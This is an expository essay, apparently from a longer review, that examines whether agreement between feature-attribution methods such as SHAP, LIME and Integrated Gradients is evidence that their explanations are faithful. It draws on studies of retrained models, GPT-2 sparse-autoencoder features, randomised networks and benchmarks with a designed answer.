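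- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first has the higher attribution and another in which the second does. Suppose the features are income and the ratio of debt to income, and a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must put one of them first, say income. Because it is stable, it must then put income first for every model. But because it is faithful, it must put the debt ratio first for a model in which the debt ratio has the higher attribution, which is a contradiction.

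The assumption matters most, and it fails if training always produces the same model or if one feature is so much more useful that every model prefers it. When two features are interchangeable and training is random, each ranks first about half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

The proof does not depend on how a method computes its attributions, so the theorem applies to every method and any combination of methods. SHAP, LIME and occlusion could all rank income first for one model and all rank the debt ratio first after retraining. They would agree both times, so a researcher who had trained only one model would see no sign of a problem.

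Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They average the SHAP scores over many independently trained models and report a tie when the average gap between two features is too small to distinguish from chance. The number of models required is about

2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average gap and σ is how much the gap varies from model to model. If σ equals Δ, three models are enough, and if σ is three times Δ, it takes 25. If the features are truly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models can separate them.

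Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial order*, had already proposed a stricter rule, which is to keep an ordering of two features only if it holds for every network. Adding another network can then remove an ordering but never reverse it. They trained about 1,000 neural networks on each of two datasets, one of them on house prices, and explained the predictions with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Many of the orderings in the averaged scores did not survive, but enough did to be informative.

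For someone studying the data, agreement between models is therefore more useful than agreement between methods, but it does not solve the problem of suppressors. In the blood-test example, any linear formula that diagnoses every patient correctly has to subtract some multiple of sex from the reading. A thousand linear models trained to perfect accuracy would all use sex, so the usual methods would credit it in all of them. Haufe and colleagues warn that people who repeatedly see a suppressor highlighted, because its role is stable in this way, may conclude that it carries essential information about the target.

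## Whether agreement tracks measured effects

If agreement between methods is evidence of faithfulness, the scores they agree on should predict what happens when someone changes the model's inputs or internal parts. In Ma and Wang's results on brain recordings, close agreement went with accurate scores for one model and inaccurate scores for another. Other researchers have since measured effects inside a language model, run the methods on networks that have learned nothing, and built models whose correct explanation they knew in advance.

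### Features inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, worked with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and one-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative. They scored parts of the model's internal activity rather than words. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a long list of features (32,768 in this case), only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each feature has a recognisable meaning.

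Attribution methods need an output to explain, so Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a review's sentiment from the features. The linear probe classified 76% of reviews correctly. The other probe, a small neural network that uses 116 of the more frequently active features, classified 74% correctly. They needed the network because SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input return identical scores for a linear probe.

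They averaged each method's scores over 2,000 reviews and ranked the 116 features by the size of the average. On the network probe, the Spearman correlation was 0.80 between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input.

They then measured each feature's effect. They raised one feature's activity at the end of a review, converted the features back into GPT-2's internal activity, and let the model continue. The effect is the change in how strongly GPT-2 favours "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

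| Probe | Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Network | Size of the probe's weights | −0.01 | (no sign) |
| Linear | All three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

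After a correction for multiple tests, only SHAP's and Integrated Gradients' correlations with size remained significant for the network probe. Four of the eight results for the linear probe remained significant, but three of those are the same number, counted once for each method. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the features throughout the review instead of only at the end, no results remained significant for the network probe. No results remained significant in ten random samples of 20 features either, though samples that small would usually miss a correlation of 0.28.

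Low correlations could mean that the scores are wrong or that the measurement is too crude, so the researchers also made edits with a known effect. In one set of reviews they deleted the only emotional word, and in another they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then used the AUROC to measure how well the scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. The AUROC is the chance that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

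SHAP's AUROC was 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for deletions. GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the right direction for 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions, so a failure by GPT-2 to respond to the edit does not fully explain the low score on deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, with no single change large enough to detect. The position of the edit may also matter, because they read the features at the end of the sentence, right after the inserted word, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence.

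### How far the GPT-2 result reaches

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods "is not evidence of causal faithfulness". Their figures do show that methods can agree well and still predict effects badly. If SHAP and Integrated Gradients had only the measured effects in common, we would expect a correlation between them of roughly 0.28 × 0.28, or 0.08, but it was 0.62. Measurement noise could account for part of the gap, but the methods probably agree mostly for some other reason.

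One reason is that both methods explain the same probe, whereas the effects are measured in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose to measure them there because people who score these features usually want to learn about the language model. But a probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word. An attribution could then describe the probe perfectly and still fail to match the effects in GPT-2.

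The linear probe's SHAP scores are exact, but their correlation with the size of the effects is only 0.26. A low correlation in this experiment therefore doesn't prove that a method has misdescribed the probe. A fairer test would change a feature and record the probe's own output.

The near-zero correlations with direction have a further cause, which follows from the formula for the linear probe. A feature's average score is

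weight × (its average in the explained reviews − its average in the baseline reviews)

The explained reviews and the 100 baseline reviews are random draws from the same collection, so the difference between a feature's averages in the two sets is mostly chance, and so is its sign. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2, so it always pushes the probe towards "positive". If its average is 0.48 in the explained reviews and 0.50 in the baseline reviews, its average score is −0.04. The weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with direction was 0.41.

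SHAP's averages for the network probe should mostly cancel out in the same way. All three methods also used the same 100 baseline reviews. A feature that happened to be unusually common in those reviews would tend to get a large score from every method, so some of the agreement may be due to chance in which reviews were sampled.

Scores for individual reviews avoid the cancellation and are a better guide to the direction of effects than averaged scores, though still a weak one. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features in 100 separate reviews, the average correlation between SHAP's scores for each review and the direction of the effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network. For the averaged scores, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.44.

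The experiment also does not show whether agreement is informative about particular features, because Xie and Al-Moubayed compared whole rankings, which gives one overall level of agreement for one model and one task. Testing this would require separating the features on which the methods agree closely from those on which they differ, and checking whether the scores predict the effects better in the first group.

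One result in the table slightly favours relying on agreement. On the network probe, the size of the weights had almost no correlation with any of the three methods, and it was also the worst guide to the size of the effects. On the linear probe, though, the weights were the best guide to the direction of the effects, so discarding the measure that disagreed with the others would have helped on the network probe but hurt on the linear one.

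### Effects measured on the model being explained

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) avoided the mismatch between probe and model. They trained 85 models on a table of Californian house prices and 85 on a table of wine quality, then kept the 16 most accurate for housing and the 27 most accurate for wine. They explained predictions with SHAP and LIME, shifted each feature by a fixed amount, and measured how much the same model's prediction changed.

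| | SHAP | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.63 | 0.71 | about 0 |
| Wine quality | 0.29 | 0.31 | about 0 |

These are average Spearman correlations between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the changes. The housing figures are far better than anything in the main GPT-2 results, so attributions can predict measured effects quite well for the right model. The wine figures are no better than those for GPT-2. Spieker and colleagues blame the wine data's eleven correlated chemical features.

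SHAP and LIME both did well on one dataset and both did badly on another. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) proposes agreement as a proxy for faithfulness, but with the caveat, which fits this pattern, that two different methods with similar results are "likely similarly (un)faithful". If so, the lender can infer from a match that SHAP and LIME are about equally good, but still has to find out how good they are.

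Spieker and colleagues also compared explanations across models. LIME gave the same top feature to virtually every wine model for every wine they tested, even though the models came from two different families. Despite this near-perfect agreement, LIME's wine scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured changes. The researchers cannot tell whether one feature dominates or whether LIME hides differences between the models.

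When two models shared a top feature, shifting it moved both predictions in the same direction about 98% of the time for housing and 86% for wine. This is limited support, because accurate models make similar predictions and would often move together anyway. When SHAP named different top features for two models, each model was more sensitive to its own top feature in only 24% of cases for housing and 34% for wine. So most of these differences in explanation did not match the expected difference in behaviour.

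There is better evidence that agreement between models helps people who want to learn about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that when equally accurate models agreed more, their explanations more closely matched the process that generated the data, and that this link was stronger for SHAP than for LIME.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

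Another way to test a method is to run it on a network that has learned no real connection between images and labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests for methods that draw heatmaps over images. In one, they compared the heatmaps for a trained network with those for a network of the same design with random weights. In the other, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a lorry might be labelled "dog", and compared its heatmaps with the original ones.

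Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and its variants barely changed in either test. They also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network, and would agree with that output on almost any photograph. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that such explanation methods had scored well on other measures of quality.

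Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, want researchers to make such comparisons routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. It involved thousands of statistical tests with no correction for their number, and some came out positive by chance.

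Méloux and colleagues list cases in which feature attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders all gave plausible results for random networks. They propose a test that works for any of these techniques. Researchers choose a score for how good an explanation is, calculate it for the trained network, and then repeat the whole procedure on many copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is

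p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

For attribution methods, they suggest using the correlation between the attributions and measured effects as the score. In the GPT-2 study, this would mean repeating the experiment on randomised copies of GPT-2 and checking whether 0.28 is higher than the correlations for those copies. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked only whether the correlation was higher than zero.

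Méloux and colleagues tried their test on probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activity of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, which would normally count as a finding, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomised copies of BERT. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and if just one copy does as well as the original, the p-value rises to 0.095, so the test could easily miss a modest difference. It did detect a difference for parts of speech, in probes on BERT's middle layers.

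We could also compare agreement on trained and random networks. High agreement on random networks would show that the methods don't need a well-trained model in order to agree, but not that they are wrong. A linear model with random weights still calculates something, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients would agree perfectly about it and be right. The heatmap tests are stronger evidence against a method because a trained network and a random one calculate different things, so the same heatmap is unlikely to explain both accurately. Méloux and colleagues themselves call passing a test against random networks a very low bar.

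### Training models so that methods agree

Agreement is also something people can aim for directly. Schwarzschild and colleagues train a model to make accurate predictions and, at the same time, to have explanations that match. During training, the model tries to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × [μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson]

where the two correlations compare the scores that two attribution methods give for the same input. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement, and μ sets the balance between matching ranks and matching raw scores. (The printed formula adds the correlations instead of subtracting them, which would reward disagreement.)

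Small neural networks were trained on three tabular datasets to increase agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. For Californian house prices, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on new data. More surprisingly, agreement also rose between methods not used in the training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, little better than the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On the electricity-price dataset, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and on all three datasets they remained more accurate than a linear model.

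The spread of agreement to other methods makes sense if training changes the shape of the model. Keeping the slope constant, as a linear model does, is an easy way to make the slope at the input match the average slope along the path. Schwarzschild and colleagues took flat slices through the input space and fitted a linear function to the network's output on each one, and the fit improved as they increased λ.

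That explanation is incomplete, because they also made networks more linear with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, and agreement hardly changed. One possible reason is that small ripples, as in Srinivas's example, can make the slope of a nearly straight function vary widely. The training penalty acts on the slopes, while the linear fit mainly reflects the overall shape.

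The researchers worried that the methods might now agree on meaningless scores, so they added columns of random numbers to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one random column among its top five features in 11.8% of explanations of ordinary networks and 9.1% of explanations of networks trained to make the methods agree. Random rankings would do so more than 98% of the time. In the worst case they found, SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%.

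This rules out the simplest way of faking agreement, but it is only weak evidence that the methods rank the real features correctly. It also doesn't show whether a highly ranked random column is a mistake, because a network can rely on noise that happened to fit its training data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that more agreement does not in itself make a model easier to interpret. It helps if the network has become simpler, because one explanation then holds over a wider range of inputs. But a lender that trained its model to increase agreement could not cite that agreement as independent confirmation, since the training would have produced it. People can also manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on.

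### Models with a designed answer

The most direct check is to compare the methods' explanations with a known answer. Designing the data is not enough to provide one, because the network may not use every feature that determines the label. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that left out the central objects would have been faithful to the network but wrong if judged by how the data was designed.

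Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network recognises certain colours, counts the pixels of each, and reports which colour is most common. Every pixel in a coloured patch contributes equally, for or against a given answer, and the background contributes nothing. They scored each explanation method from 0 to 1 on how well its heatmap matched these contributions, and required at least 0.5 to pass.

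- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the image's true background, a very dark grey. They failed when it was black, which is a common default.
- LIME has to divide an image into regions before it scores them. It passed with one program for doing this and failed with another.
- DeepSHAP, the version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often got their signs wrong.

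The failure with the black baseline matters most for anyone who relies on agreement between methods. Only Integrated Gradients uses gradients, but one small mistake in a setting it shared with occlusion made both methods give much of the credit to pixels that had no effect.

The hand-built network also exposed a weakness in measured effects. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods with three masking tests and compared the rankings with the true one. They did this for one network that ignored unfamiliar colours and another that reacted to them unpredictably, as trained networks often do.

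| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds the highest-scoring pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes the highest-scoring pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compares total scores with the effect of removing groups of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The figures are Spearman correlations with the true ranking of the methods. With the more realistic network, the insertion test was useless for ranking the methods. Attributions can therefore differ from measured effects because the measurement is flawed, and agreement with a single masking test is not conclusive evidence that they are correct.

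Zhang and colleagues present their test as a way to catch bad methods, and stress that passing it does not prove a method faithful elsewhere. Their network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, but it still differs from a trained network. They did not study transformers.

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) kept trained models but designed the data more carefully. They made the features independent, so that a model could not substitute one for another, and proved that the most accurate model on such data must follow the designed answer. For logistic regression, they used the model's coefficients as the correct explanation, including on real data.

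Using coefficients as the standard largely determines in advance which methods score well. On a dataset of home-equity loans, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the coefficients, LIME had 0.95, and SHAP and gradient times input had 0.29 each. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so the plain gradient was certain to get a perfect score. Integrated Gradients could get one only if the software left out the usual multiplication by each feature's distance from the baseline.

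A correct explanation can fail this test, as the loan formula shows. For the refused applicant, SHAP with the average applicant as baseline gives scores of −5, −10, −8 and −1, which are exactly right. The formula's coefficients are 0.5, −1, 2 and 1. Ranked by magnitude, the scores and coefficients have a Spearman correlation of only 0.32, close to SHAP's result on the real loans. With zeros as the baseline, the scores would be 30, −20, 8 and 4, which are equally correct, but their correlation with the coefficients would be −0.63.

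SHAP and gradient times input agreed with each other and did badly on this benchmark, but they measured contributions and the benchmark tested sensitivity, so this is not an example of two methods agreeing on a mistake. *OpenXAI* also has a test that needs no known answer. It adds a little noise to the top-ranked features and records the change in the prediction. SHAP did only slightly better than random scores on this test for the home-equity loans, but because the noise is small, this test also measures sensitivity. Shanklin and colleagues found the same kind of conflict between other tests of faithfulness.

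Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, object that gradients "are not suitable ground-truth values" for methods that divide a model's output among its features. They say the ideal score for a linear model is proportional to the coefficient times the feature's value. They generated data by adding up known effects of separate features, trained neural networks on it, and measured how closely each method's scores for a feature followed its true effect across 1,000 cases.

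By this standard the order is reversed. SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, with average values as the baseline, agreed closely with each other and tracked the true effects well. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did little better than guessing, and for features with only two values they often pointed the wrong way. But when Koenen and Wright tested only whether methods could identify which 10 of 20 features mattered at all, the plain gradient was among the best methods for linear effects.

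This is the clearest case of agreement and accuracy going together, and also the easiest. When a model only adds up separate effects, Integrated Gradients and SHAP must return the same scores if their baselines match. The simulated data had no correlated features or interactions, which cause many of the conflicts between methods in practice, and Koenen and Wright left interactions to future work.
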